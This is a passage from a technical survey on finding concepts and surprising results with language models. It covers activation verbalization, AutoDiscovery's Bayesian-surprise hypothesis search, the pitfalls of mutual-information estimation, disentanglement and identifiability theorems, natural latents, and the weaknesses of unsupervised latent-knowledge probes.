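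They also found that more training on reconstruction can make descriptions less useful. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 iterations. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing the historical period of a book and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as the reconstructions improved. One possible reason is that there are easier ways to identify an activation than describing what the model is doing. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, so an NLA could achieve most of a good score by quoting the text.

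*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) drops activation reconstruction and instead trains a system to recover the source text from an activation. The reward depends on whether another model can use the recovered text to answer questions about the original's gist and details, and on whether the names and numbers match. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the system scored 0.61 on such questions, compared with 0.49 for the best other method tested, but the comparison didn't include NLAs. The new reward also raised the share of highly repetitive outputs from under 1% to 28%. Because it measures fidelity to the source text, it doesn't reward the system for reporting anything the model under study has inferred but the text doesn't say, such as the native language of an essay's writer.

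## Searching data for results that change beliefs

Methods based on subjective interestingness need users to write down what they believe, which they rarely do in full. A language model can stand in for this written account because its training text contains much of what people believe. A program can query the model about whether a claim is true, test the claim on data, and query the model again. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches datasets this way and keeps the claims on which the model's answer changed.

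The approach assumes that Bayesian surprise has something to do with what people notice. The best-known evidence for that comes from eye movements.

### Where people look

Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching 50 clips of crowded streets, video games and television, which lasted a little over 25 minutes in total. Four people watched each clip. The recordings contained 10,192 saccades, the quick jumps the eye makes from one point to another.

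A program calculated how surprising each patch of the picture was at each moment. It ran 72 simple detectors on every patch, for features such as colour, orientation and motion, and kept a probability distribution over models of what the patch looks like. The surprise of a new frame was the KL divergence between the distribution after the frame and the one before it. Itti and Baldi compared the surprise at the places where people looked next with the surprise at random places. They did the same for five other measures, including motion, the entropy of a patch, and "saliency", which here meant how much of an outlier a patch was.

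Surprise separated the two sets of places best, scoring nearly 20% higher than saliency and 60% higher than entropy. People aimed 72% of their saccades at places that were more surprising than average, and the figure rose to 84% for saccades on which all four viewers agreed. Chance was probably below 50%, because a few very surprising places pulled the average up. Surprise differs from saliency in that a blinking light remains an outlier for as long as it blinks but is surprising only for a moment.

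This is good evidence about attention, but the program's beliefs were about patches of pixels, not about anything the viewers knew or cared about. In a similar experiment, *Characterizing surprise in humans and monkeys* (Berg, Boehnke and colleagues, 2006) found that only 59% of human gaze shifts went to places of above-average surprise, and that agreement with the model ranged from 35% to 77% depending on the type of clip.

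More surprise isn't always better. Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, found that monkeys, like people, attend most to moderately surprising events. They propose that a learner with limited capacity should seek only as much information as it can process, a limit that is missing from a program that maximises surprise.

### Hypotheses and concepts

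AutoDiscovery searches for hypotheses, which in this system are statements in ordinary language about how some variables are related under some conditions, such as "neighbouring river basins in South America have fish that evolve at similar rates". A hypothesis is different from a concept such as "Is this a complaint?", which sorts reviews. "Complaints are longer than other reviews" is a hypothesis because it relates that concept to another variable, length.

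The system can still create concepts, because its instructions encourage it to combine columns of the dataset into new variables. One analysis of Alzheimer's data used a score called "vascular burden", which appears to be a composite of this kind. But the system is rewarded for the hypothesis rather than the variables in it, so a user who wants concepts would have to collect the variables that keep appearing in surprising results and check what each one means.

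The system receives a dataset, a description of its columns and a budget of 500 hypotheses, with no research question. It then repeats five steps:

1. The program chooses an earlier hypothesis to build on.
2. A language model reads that hypothesis, the ones it grew out of and all their results. It plans a new experiment on the data and predicts the outcome. The prediction is the new hypothesis.
3. Other agents, also language models, write Python code for the experiment, correct errors and review whether the code followed the plan.
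4. The program samples the language model's belief in the hypothesis, first without the result and then with it.
5. If the average belief has crossed 0.5, the hypothesis earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns 0. The program credits the reward to the hypothesis and to all its ancestors.

The first step uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The hypotheses form a tree, and each has a score:

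score(H) = surprises in H's branch / N(H) + C √(2 ln N(parent) / N(H))

N(H) is the number of times the search has visited the branch. The first term favours branches that have produced many surprises, and the second favours branches the search has hardly tried. With C = 1 and a parent with 100 visits, a branch with 20 surprises in 40 visits scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. A branch with 4 surprises in 10 visits scores 0.40 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the search explores it next despite its lower rate of surprises.

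### Turning answers into beliefs

A single "true" or "false" doesn't show how strongly a language model believes something. AutoDiscovery therefore asks the same question n times and counts the answers. If k answers are "true" before the test and j are "true" after it, the two beliefs are

before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

after: Beta(1 + k + j, 1 + (n − k) + (n − j))

A Beta distribution expresses uncertainty about a probability, in this case the probability that the data support the hypothesis. Beta(a, b) has mean a / (a + b) and becomes narrower as a and b grow. The second distribution pools the answers from before and after the test. The Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence of the second distribution from the first.

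Suppose the program collects ten answers before the test and ten after. Eight are "true" before the test, which gives Beta(9, 3) with a mean of 0.75. None is "true" afterwards, which gives Beta(9, 13) with a mean of 0.41. The surprise is 3.16 nats (4.56 bits), and the hypothesis is rewarded because the mean has crossed 0.5. If all ten answers are "true" afterwards, the mean rises to 0.86 and the hypothesis gets no reward.

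| "True" before, of 10 | "True" after, of 10 | Mean before | Mean after | Surprise (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 3.16 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 4.71 | 0 |

The last two rows show that the reward can differ sharply from Bayesian surprise. If the model's answers shift from slightly favoring a hypothesis to slightly opposing it, the reward is full, although the surprise is only half a nat. If all ten answers agree at first and nine then reverse, the reward is zero, although this is the largest surprise in the table. For a hypothesis the model initially believes, the mean falls to 0.5 only if k + j is at most n. A stronger initial belief therefore requires a more complete reversal, so this reward works worst on findings that would overturn firm beliefs.

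The number of nats also depends on how many times the program queries the model. With 30 queries instead of ten and the same proportions (24 "true" before and none after), the surprise is 9.9 nats instead of 3.2, even though the evidence is the same. The formula treats repeated answers from one model as independent observations of the world, which they aren't.

Agarwal and colleagues defend the pooling with a small experiment. GPT-4o's belief in "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" had a mean of 0.96. After they gave it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers averaged 0.51, as if it had no prior belief. Pooling the new answers with the old ones gave 0.74, about halfway between the two means, as it must be when both rounds have the same number of answers. Pooling does prevent the prior from being discarded altogether. But if the model's second answers already reflect its prior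 knowledge, pooling counts that knowledge twice.

### What the search found

Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science. With GPT-4o, tree search found 5% to 29% more hypotheses that were surprising than the other search methods did, and it did best on 17 of the datasets. The other methods included proposing hypotheses independently, following one long chain, and always expanding the most successful branch. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, tree search did no better than always expanding the most successful branch. They suspect that reasoning models propose fewer duplicates, so a better search method has less effect.

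A much simpler program also did respectably, finding an average of 109 distinct surprises per dataset. It listed up to a million subsets of the data, ran standard statistical tests on them in under ten minutes, and used a language model only to word the results, remove duplicates and supply beliefs. AutoDiscovery needs about 75 seconds per hypothesis, or over ten hours for 500. Agarwal and colleagues consider the simpler program's findings shallow and suggest using it for the first pass.

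Most of the surprises were hypotheses that the model had rated likely and the data didn't support. This is expected, because the system proposes hypotheses by predicting what an experiment will show, so it mostly proposes ones it rates likely. But in a small dataset, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. One of the example analyses uses data from 80 people to test whether education changes how brain pathology relates to memory scores, and finds no effect. A model that treats "not significant" as "false" will report a surprise even when the dataset was too small to detect an effect, so it is worth checking the sample size and confidence interval behind each reversal.

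The code seems reliable. Annotators on the research team examined 175 experiments on one dataset and judged about 98% of them valid and faithfully implemented.

### Are the findings surprising to people?

Agarwal and colleagues compared four rewards for the search. One was based on whether the language model's belief in a hypothesis crossed 0.5. The other three were the shares of "yes" answers when the model was asked directly whether the hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject then rated 1,620 of the resulting hypotheses, with three people rating each one.

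| Reward for the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise (belief crosses 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column shows that measuring a change in the language model's beliefs predicts human surprise far better than asking the model whether it is surprised. This result suggests that the model's prior is a reasonable substitute for an educated person's, at least on these four datasets.

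The other two columns hardly vary. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that "interesting" and "useful" are too vague to guide a search. An equally good explanation is that searching for surprise didn't produce anything people found more interesting or useful than the alternatives did. A user who wants useful findings has no reason yet to prefer this reward.

The 0.67 also needs care, because the raters the abstract calls "domain experts" were recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, and some had little familiarity with the field in question. Each person rated their belief in a hypothesis only once, and was never shown the result and asked again. The figure therefore presumably measures how often a person's belief disagreed with the outcome, not how often the outcome would have changed their mind. In addition, the rates for raters with low, medium and high familiarity were 0.64,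 0.66 and 0.62, and an ordinary average of those can't be 0.67. These problems are unlikely to reverse the gap between this reward and the others, because it is so wide.

### Changes to the method

In February 2026 the team published a changelog describing changes that replace much of the original scoring. The model now chooses among "definitely false", "maybe false", "uncertain", "maybe true" and "definitely true", which count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It can also decline to comment, which helps distinguish ignorance, which gives a wide distribution, from evenly balanced evidence, which gives a narrow one around 0.5.

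The stated reason is that true/false answers exaggerate beliefs. AutoDiscovery's sampling temperature of 0.7 would cause this, because it makes likely answers likelier. If a model gives "true" a probability of 75%, its answers would average about 0.83, compared with 0.75 at a temperature of 1.

The search now also bases its reward on the shift in the mean instead of the KL divergence, and the reward grows with the size of the shift instead of jumping from 0 to 1. In the ten-answer table, the shifts are 0.34, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.37, so the near-total reversal in the last row now ranks first. This is a clear improvement, but the shift in the mean is not strictly Bayesian surprise, and it misses any change that only makes a belief firmer. The team also divides each shift by the largest one possible under the current settings to make results from runs with different numbers of questions comparable.

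### Surprises that earlier findings already implied

The original system ignores earlier experiments each time it asks for the model's prior. If it discovers that richer households save more, it can later earn another reward for discovering that poorer households save less. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often this happens.

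Before asking for the prior, they showed the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, the average number of surprises fell from 85.1 to 53.3. They describe the difference, a net drop of about 37.5%, as spurious surprises that earlier findings had already implied. Of the original surprises, 53.5% disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared because earlier findings were sometimes misleading. Showing the model every earlier result worked slightly less well than showing it 25, and in longer runs it used over eight times as many tokens.

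Experts in neuroscience and social science did a similar exercise with the five most similar earlier findings. They agreed that those findings were relevant to 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience (30%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). So the problem is real, but the experts found it less often than the model did. The samples are small, and the paper's appendix on the expert study still had "TBA" in place of the details.

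The obvious remedy is to reward only what remains surprising after the update. Agarwal and colleagues tried it and got almost exactly the same number of genuine surprises as before. The reward affects which branch the search extends, but the program then picks at random from the hypotheses waiting on that branch. They therefore changed how it picks:

- The program discards near-duplicates of hypotheses it has already tested.
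- It discards a hypothesis if the earlier findings move the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, since they have probably given away the answer.
- Among the rest, it chooses the one least similar in meaning to what it has already tested.

Each rule catches something that the others miss. For example, the negation of a recent finding can be far in meaning from most earlier hypotheses, but the model's belief in it will have changed a lot.

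In runs of 500 hypotheses, the three rules together raised the number of remaining surprises by 31%, or about 41 per run. Much of that gain comes from removing duplicates, since the gain over the old search with duplicate removal is 13%. The same language model supplies the beliefs for the filter and the final count, so part of the gain may come from the search adapting to that model's tendencies. A study of whether people find the extra results surprising would settle this.

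The second rule can reject hypotheses that are worth testing. Suppose the model gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5, earlier findings raise it to 0.9, and a test would show that the hypothesis is false. That result would be among the most valuable available, because it would contradict what the search had found so far. But the filter discards the hypothesis untested because the belief moved by 0.4. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when the evidence conflicts. A designer could reserve part of the budget for hypotheses that the filter rejects.

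### Does surprise show that a system is learning?

Wang and colleagues object to Bayesian surprise on broader grounds. Besides shrinking as data accumulate, it scores one observation at a time, and it has no lower threshold that would warn that learning has stopped. They propose to track the mutual information between a system's inputs and outputs instead. Mutual information surprise is the change in the estimate after m new observations:

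MIS = Î(n + m) − Î(n)

They treat the change as normal while it stays within

ln(n + m) − ln n ± √(2m ln(2/ρ)) × ln(n + m) / (n + m)

where ρ is the accepted rate of false alarms. With 100 old observations, 20 new ones and ρ = 0.1, the range runs from −0.25 to 0.62 nats. Its centre lies above zero because of how the estimate works. If no input or output value has yet occurred twice, the standard estimate is exactly ln n, so it grows with the sample even when there is nothing to learn.

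Wang and colleagues tested the measure on a system whose output is the last digit of its input. The measure stayed in range during ordinary exploration. It fell below the range when the system observed the same point 100 times and when the outputs became random. It rose above the range when noise disappeared or new kinds of output appeared. Shannon and Bayesian surprise gave erratic or steadily drifting values with no obvious threshold. Wang and colleagues then used the measure to direct ten mobile sensors in a simulation of drifting pollution. When the measure leaves its range, the system explores more or less widely, or splits its data into old and new in case the process has changed. The resulting maps had lower and steadier errors with all four sampling strategies they tried.

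As a monitor for an automated laboratory or a sensor network, this looks useful. As a replacement for Bayesian surprise, it has three problems.

Wang and colleagues define Bayesian surprise as a change in beliefs about a model's parameters, but the version they computed for the comparison measures changes in the model's predictions.

The formula also has no term for a learner. It depends only on the recorded inputs and outputs, so a system that stores its data and learns nothing gets the same score as one that understands them perfectly. The score also varies with the system's choice of inputs. Observing one point 100 times lowers it, even though the system loses no information.

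The measure also doesn't solve the problem that motivated it. Wang and colleagues criticised Bayesian surprise because a single long-lived J particle would produce very little of it. Their own rule needs at least two new observations to detect a surprise, so it would miss a single particle too.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces an older answer to the worry about learning through the research on artificial curiosity. Early systems earned a reward for every wrong prediction and could get stuck watching a noisy television, because noise stays unpredictable. Later systems earned a reward for how fast their predictions improved, which drops to zero for noise. But improvement is hard to estimate. In WorldLLM, a system that refines written theories about a simulated environment, rewarding wrong predictions worked better than rewarding improvement.

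Amayuelas and colleagues argue that most agents built on language models aren't curious, because they vary what they sample without updating any model of the world. They treat AutoDiscovery as a partial exception because it chooses experiments by what it expects to learn, but its results stay in the search tree and don't update a model. The June 2026 follow-up partly answers this criticism, since its beliefs do draw on earlier results. One test Amayuelas and colleagues propose is whether an agent that has seen evidence predicts new outcomes better than a similar agent that hasn't. The fall from 85.1 surprises to 53.3 is roughly that result, although the language model itself doesn't change.

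### Calculating beliefs instead of asking for them

AutoDiscovery depends on a language model to report its beliefs sensibly. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gets its probabilities from ordinary statistics instead. In its system, BMD, a language model proposes equations that might describe how something behaves, and a numerical program calculates how probable each one is.

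Suppose a drug slows down an enzyme. It might compete with the molecule that the enzyme acts on, or it might attach to the enzyme somewhere else. Both equations may fit the first measurements. BMD then works as follows:

1. The numerical program fits the unknown constants of each equation and calculates the equation's evidence, meaning the probability of the data averaged over all plausible values of the constants. The evidence determines the equation's probability relative to its rivals.
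2. The language model sees these probabilities and the errors that each equation still makes, and proposes new equations. The program keeps the ones with the most evidence.
3. The program chooses the next experiment by maximising the mutual information between its result and the unknowns.

For the enzyme, a good experiment adds a large amount of the molecule, because the two equations then predict different reaction rates. The quantity in step 3 is Lindley's expected information gain, and it has two parts:

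I(result; equation, constants) = I(result; equation) + I(result; constants | equation)

The first part rewards experiments that distinguish between equations, and the second rewards experiments that estimate the constants precisely. Yuh and colleagues compared maximising the sum with maximising each part alone on two benchmarks, and the sum gave a lower final error on both.

Both systems use Bayesian surprise, but at different times. BMD calculates the average surprise of an experiment before running it. AutoDiscovery runs the experiment first, measures the surprise, and assumes that related hypotheses are likely to be surprising too. BMD's approach wastes fewer experiments, but it needs a probability for every possible result, which hypotheses written as equations provide and those written in English don't.

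On four sets of simulated problems, covering enzymes, ecology and statistics, forces, and altered laws of physics, BMD had the lowest final error of the systems tested. It also recovered the exact form of the equation more often than LLM-AutoSciLab, its main rival. To find out why, Yuh and colleagues gave the same 20 observations and 12 candidate equations to four versions, all using Claude Opus 5.5.

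| Who does what | Error relative to the first row | Correct equation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Language model predicts results directly | 1.00 | – |
| Language model chooses the equation and its constants | 0.61 | 79.3% |
| Language model chooses the equation, program fits the constants | 0.37 | 79.3% |
| Program does both | 0.21 | 84.8% |

Even a strong language model is therefore considerably worse at weighing numerical evidence than a standard algorithm, which is a reason to distrust elicited beliefs whenever an algorithm could calculate them instead. For ecology and statistics, the algorithm chose the correct equation 63.0% of the time, compared with 18.5% for the language model. But for the altered laws of physics, the language model did better, with 90.0% against 78.6%. The correct equation was always among the 12 candidates, so this test doesn't show how often the language model would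 have proposed it.

Kevin Murphy's Model Discovery Agent, another system from 2026, combines the same components but approximates the information gain in a way that takes less computation. Yuh and colleagues tested BMD only in simulations, and it assigns probabilities only to the equations currently on its list. If the true law isn't among them, BMD can give a wrong one a probability close to 1.

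## How a high score can mislead

A concept can score well and still be the wrong one. The reported score may be far from the true mutual information, or it may be accurate but the same for countless other concepts. A search can also find a prominent feature that its designer didn't intend, and a concept with the right name can carry information that the name doesn't cover.

### When the estimate is wrong

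Researchers often estimate the mutual information between two long vectors, such as two views of a photograph, by training a neural network, called a critic, to score how well the two vectors go together.

The most common version is contrastive. The program takes a batch of K true pairs, for example the first and second halves of K reviews. For each first half, the critic must pick the matching second half out of all K. The estimate, known as InfoNCE, is

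I(X;Y) ≥ log₂ K − average loss

where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the critic gives to the right match. The loss can't be negative, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ K, however much information the halves share. A batch of 128 pairs gives a ceiling of 7 bits. Measuring 20 bits would need a batch of over a million pairs and about a trillion comparisons, because the critic scores every first half against every second half.

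An estimate that levels off near log₂ K, where K is the batch size, may have hit the estimator's ceiling. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports simulations with a true value of 8 bits in which the contrastive estimates stopped near 7. Doubling the batch size is a quick test, because an estimate stuck at the ceiling will rise by about a bit.

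The estimate can also be too high. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) shows that the estimate is a lower bound on mutual information only if the pairs in a batch are independent. Researchers often break this condition, for example by including other patches of the same photograph among the wrong answers.

Other estimators have no ceiling but are unstable. One of them, MINE, maximises

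E[T(x, y)] over true pairs − ln E[e^T(x, y)] over shuffled pairs

where T is the critic's score. Because of the exponential, a few rare shuffled pairs can dominate the second average, and a batch may contain none of them. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that a close relative of MINE has a variance of at least (e^I − 1)/n, even with a perfect critic, where I is the true information in nats and n is the number of shuffled pairs. With 10 nats of information and 128 pairs, the standard deviation is at least 13 nats, which is more than the quantity being measured.

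*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) compares several estimators on artificial data whose true mutual information is known. All values are in nats, and the batch size was 128.

| True value | Contrastive | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

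Every method was tuned using the true answer, so errors in practice would probably be larger. The last column shows the paper's own method, which fits one model to X alone and another to X given Y, then subtracts the second model's loss from the first's. This estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. It was 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs, which should score about zero.

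McAllester and Stratos also proved a limit on any method that guarantees, for any data, that its output is below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. With N samples (at least 50), the output of such a method will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. For a million samples, that is about 33 nats, or 47 bits.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. A million photographs that are all different could come from an endless supply or from a pool of about 70 trillion, since a sample of that size would probably contain no repeats in either case. A pool of 70 trillion has an entropy of at most 46 bits, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A method that must never overestimate mutual information therefore has to stay below roughly 46 bits, even when the supply is endless.

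This matters a great deal for concepts that are vectors or passages of text, and for objectives that compare two rich views of an item. A concept with ten classes is largely unaffected because it can carry at most 3.3 bits.

### Checking an estimate

Song and Ermon propose three tests that don't require the true value:

- If X and Y are independent, the estimate should be zero. Shuffling the pairs is enough to test this.
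- Processing X or Y should never raise the estimate, and adding a processed copy of a variable to the original should leave it unchanged.
- Two independent pairs, joined together, should give twice the estimate for one pair.

None of the estimators considered passed all three tests on images. Methods that fit generative models did badly when mutual information was low, and critic-based methods did badly when it was high. *MMG* (2025), a newer estimator based on diffusion models, passed all three tests on handwritten digits.

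Passing is necessary but doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, so Abdelaleem and colleagues also check the effect of sample size. They split the data into one to ten equal parts, estimate the mutual information in each part, and plot the average against the number of parts. If the points lie on a straight line, they extend the line to zero parts, which corresponds to unlimited data. If the points curve, they report that the estimate has failed. In one test, each pair consisted of two different images of the same digit, one covered in noise, so the images shared only the digit's identity, which is 3.32 bits of information. With 16,384 pairs, the method estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits.

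The method works when a few hidden variables account for all the dependence. With ten hidden variables linking two 500-dimensional vectors, 256 samples were enough to measure 4 bits of mutual information, but around 100,000 were not enough when the same 4 bits were spread across 500 hidden variables.

Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) show in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* that even a stable estimate can be wrong. They had previously used a critic to test whether a protein language model loses information about complex interactions between mutations faster than about simple ones. The first run gave a difference of −0.107. A second run with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017, and other reasonable ways of forming the shuffled pairs gave values from −0.011 to +0.015. For one critic they examined closely, the same code and seed gave −0.064 on one machine and +0.623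 on another.

They then planted a signal of known size in artificial data with as many dimensions as two other protein models use. Three kinds of estimator gave consistent results across seeds but recovered much less of the signal than they should have. A critic given the signal's location recovered 93% to 99% of it. Planting a known signal therefore catches an error that repeating the run would miss, and anyone reporting a small difference in mutual information should do it.

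### Tighter bounds, worse representations

Even if the estimate is sound, a better bound may not lead to more useful representations. Tschannen and colleagues tested this by cutting images of handwritten digits in half and training one network to encode the top halves and another the bottom halves, maximising the estimated information between the two encodings. They then used a linear classifier to identify the digit from the encoding of the top half. With raw pixels as input instead, the classifier was about 85% accurate.

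In one experiment, the encoders were invertible, so they could neither lose information nor gain any. The true mutual information was constant, yet both the estimate and the classifier's accuracy rose during training. The researchers then trained an invertible encoder to make the classifier's job as hard as possible. Accuracy fell well below that of the raw pixels, and the mutual information was still at its maximum. (A compressed image file is a familiar example of the same thing. It contains everything in the picture, but in a form from which a linear classifier can read very little.)

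Another experiment varied the critic. For one of the two estimators, a flexible critic gave a tighter bound than a very simple one. But the encodings trained with the flexible critic barely beat raw pixels, while those trained with the simple critic were clearly better. The final experiment trained two types of encoder to reach exactly the same estimate, and one type gave much more accurate classification.

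The likely explanation is that a simple critic can match two halves only if their encodings are already similar, so it forces the encoders to put related items close together. Maximizing mutual information does not by itself require this. The quality of the concepts therefore depends partly on the critic's simplicity, and replacing it with a better critic may make them worse.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, offer a measure that fits these results better. Ordinary mutual information assumes an observer who knows the true probabilities. Theirs assumes an observer who has learned from a limited dataset d:

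I(Y → X | d) = H(X | d) − H(X | Y, d)

Here each H is the observer's average Shannon surprise on real data. The resulting quantity can rise when a program converts Y into a more convenient form, and it can be negative when Y makes the observer's predictions worse. Under a weak assumption, it never exceeds the true mutual information. With very few training examples, vectors from the language model BERT gave such an observer less information about grammatical labels than a guess based on how common each label was. This quantity is more relevant for someone who wants usable concepts, although it depends on the choice of observer and dataset.

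### Many solutions with the same score

Earlier examples showed that every even two-way split of a collection carries one bit. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves a much more general result for continuous variables. A representation is disentangled if each of its variables corresponds to one underlying factor, such as an object's size or brightness. The theorem implies that data alone can't reveal which representation is disentangled.

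Suppose that two or more independent factors z generate the data. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. The proof constructs such a function:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard bell curve. The factors now form a perfectly round cloud.
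3. Rotate the cloud. A round cloud looks the same after any rotation, but each new coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, so that each new coordinate has the distribution of the original factor.

Suppose size and brightness are independent and follow the same bell curve. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2, which are also independent and follow bell curves. A generative model that first rotates them back will produce exactly the same images. The two descriptions therefore have the same likelihood, the same mutual information with the data and the same total correlation (zero), so any objective built only from these quantities gives both descriptions the same score.

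Disentangling could still work in practice despite the theorem, because real training methods favor some solutions over others. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method, and a lucky seed with a poor setting could beat an unlucky seed with a good one. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

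As with groupings, if runs find different variables but score the same, those sets of variables are tied under the objective. A designer can check whether two runs found the same variables by correlating every variable from one with every variable from the other. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that there is no tie, because all the runs share an architecture and may share its bias.

### What it takes to identify the true concepts

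Later theorems get around the impossibility result by assuming more about the data. Some assume that concepts combine linearly, and others that each pixel depends on only one object. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) avoids assumptions of that kind but requires a class label for each item, such as the species of animal in a photograph.

Their main condition, structural diversity, requires that for every concept, there is a class that has it and a group of other classes that lack it but together have all the other concepts. Suppose the concepts are wings, stripes and hooves, and the classes are bees (wings and stripes), zebras (stripes and hooves) and winged horses (wings and hooves). The condition holds for wings because bees have them, while zebras lack them and have both other concepts. It also holds for stripes and hooves.

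The class labels distinguish the true concepts from rotated mixtures that score equally well. If a variable mixed wings with hooves, all three classes would affect it, whereas only two affect each true concept. The theorem rules out such mixtures by considering only solutions with no more links between classes and variables than the true solution has.

Under this condition and several technical ones, any model that fits the data perfectly recovers each class-dependent concept, up to its order in the list and a one-to-one change of scale. Where the condition fails for some concepts, a weaker result still holds, and the model separates what is unique to one class from everything in another. But if every breed of dog in a collection barks and is furry, the data provide no way to separate barking from furriness.

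Zheng and colleagues recovered the concepts much more accurately on artificial data that met the conditions than on data that didn't. In photographs of clothes, they found variables that changed sleeve length or heel height. This is encouraging, but they picked the variables that varied most and named them themselves. In photographs of faces, some concepts remained mixed together.

The theorem doesn't apply to a collection with no labels. But many collections have something that could serve as a class, such as the product under review or the shop that sold it. The structural diversity condition is worth checking with a table of classes and expected concepts before relying on such labels.

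### When two observers must share a concept

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, take a different approach in *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025). Their "natural latents" are concepts that one observer can expect another to have, even if they describe the world in quite different terms.

Divide the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂. In the simplest version, a concept A is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

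- Mediation: once A is known, the parts carry no information about each other, so I(X₁;X₂ | A) = 0.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine A, so H(A | X₁) = H(A | X₂) = 0.

If a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time and is flipped 2,000 times, the first thousand flips almost certainly reveal its bias, and so do the second thousand. Given the bias, the two sets of flips are independent. The bias is therefore a natural latent, to a very good approximation. In the four-kinds example, "has wings" is an exact natural latent if one part of the data shows wings and sex and the other shows feathers.

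Now suppose a second observer explains the dependence between the parts with a different concept, B. For any A and B,

H(A | B) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | B) + H(A | X₁) + H(A | X₂)

If B satisfies mediation and A satisfies redundancy, all three terms on the right are zero, so B determines A. This is because the two parts share A, and B accounts for everything they share. If both observers' concepts meet both conditions, each determines the other, and the two concepts differ only in name. When the conditions hold approximately, the inequality limits the disagreement in bits.

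This is a stronger result than a high score could provide, but its conditions are hard to meet. Both observers must assign the same probabilities to the data, and a natural latent may not exist. For example, the language a review is written in satisfies redundancy, because either half reveals it, but it fails mediation, because the two halves of an English review still share a product, a writer and a mood. A concept that captured all of these would be hard to infer from each half alone.

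A designer can check a candidate concept by estimating the three terms on the right, with the candidate as both A and B. The two entropies are easy to estimate if the concept has few values, since they require only a classifier for each half. The first term is the mutual information between two long texts, so all the earlier problems of estimation apply to it.

### The most prominent feature wins

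When several solutions have the same score, a search tends to find whatever is most prominent in its input rather than pick one at random, and this may not be what the designer wanted.

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a language model treats as true without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". A small classifier, or probe, reads the language model's activations for each statement and outputs a probability p that it is true. Training minimises

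[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second requires one of them to be close to 0. The probe often answered questions accurately, which suggested it had found something like the model's knowledge.

*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proves that the objective is not specific to knowledge. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of words, a probe has zero loss if it outputs 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't.

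They also showed that this happens in practice. In one test, they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to prompts about the sentiment of film reviews. CCS and two simpler methods then tended to separate the prompts by the added word instead of by sentiment. In another test, they added a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice, and the methods tended to find Alice's opinion. A probe trained with labels still found the sentiment, so the information was there, but the added feature was easier to find without labels. On questions about common misconceptions, even the wording of the prompt affected the results.

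*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence on the other side. Its method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a complete set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. It gives a set of labelled examples the score

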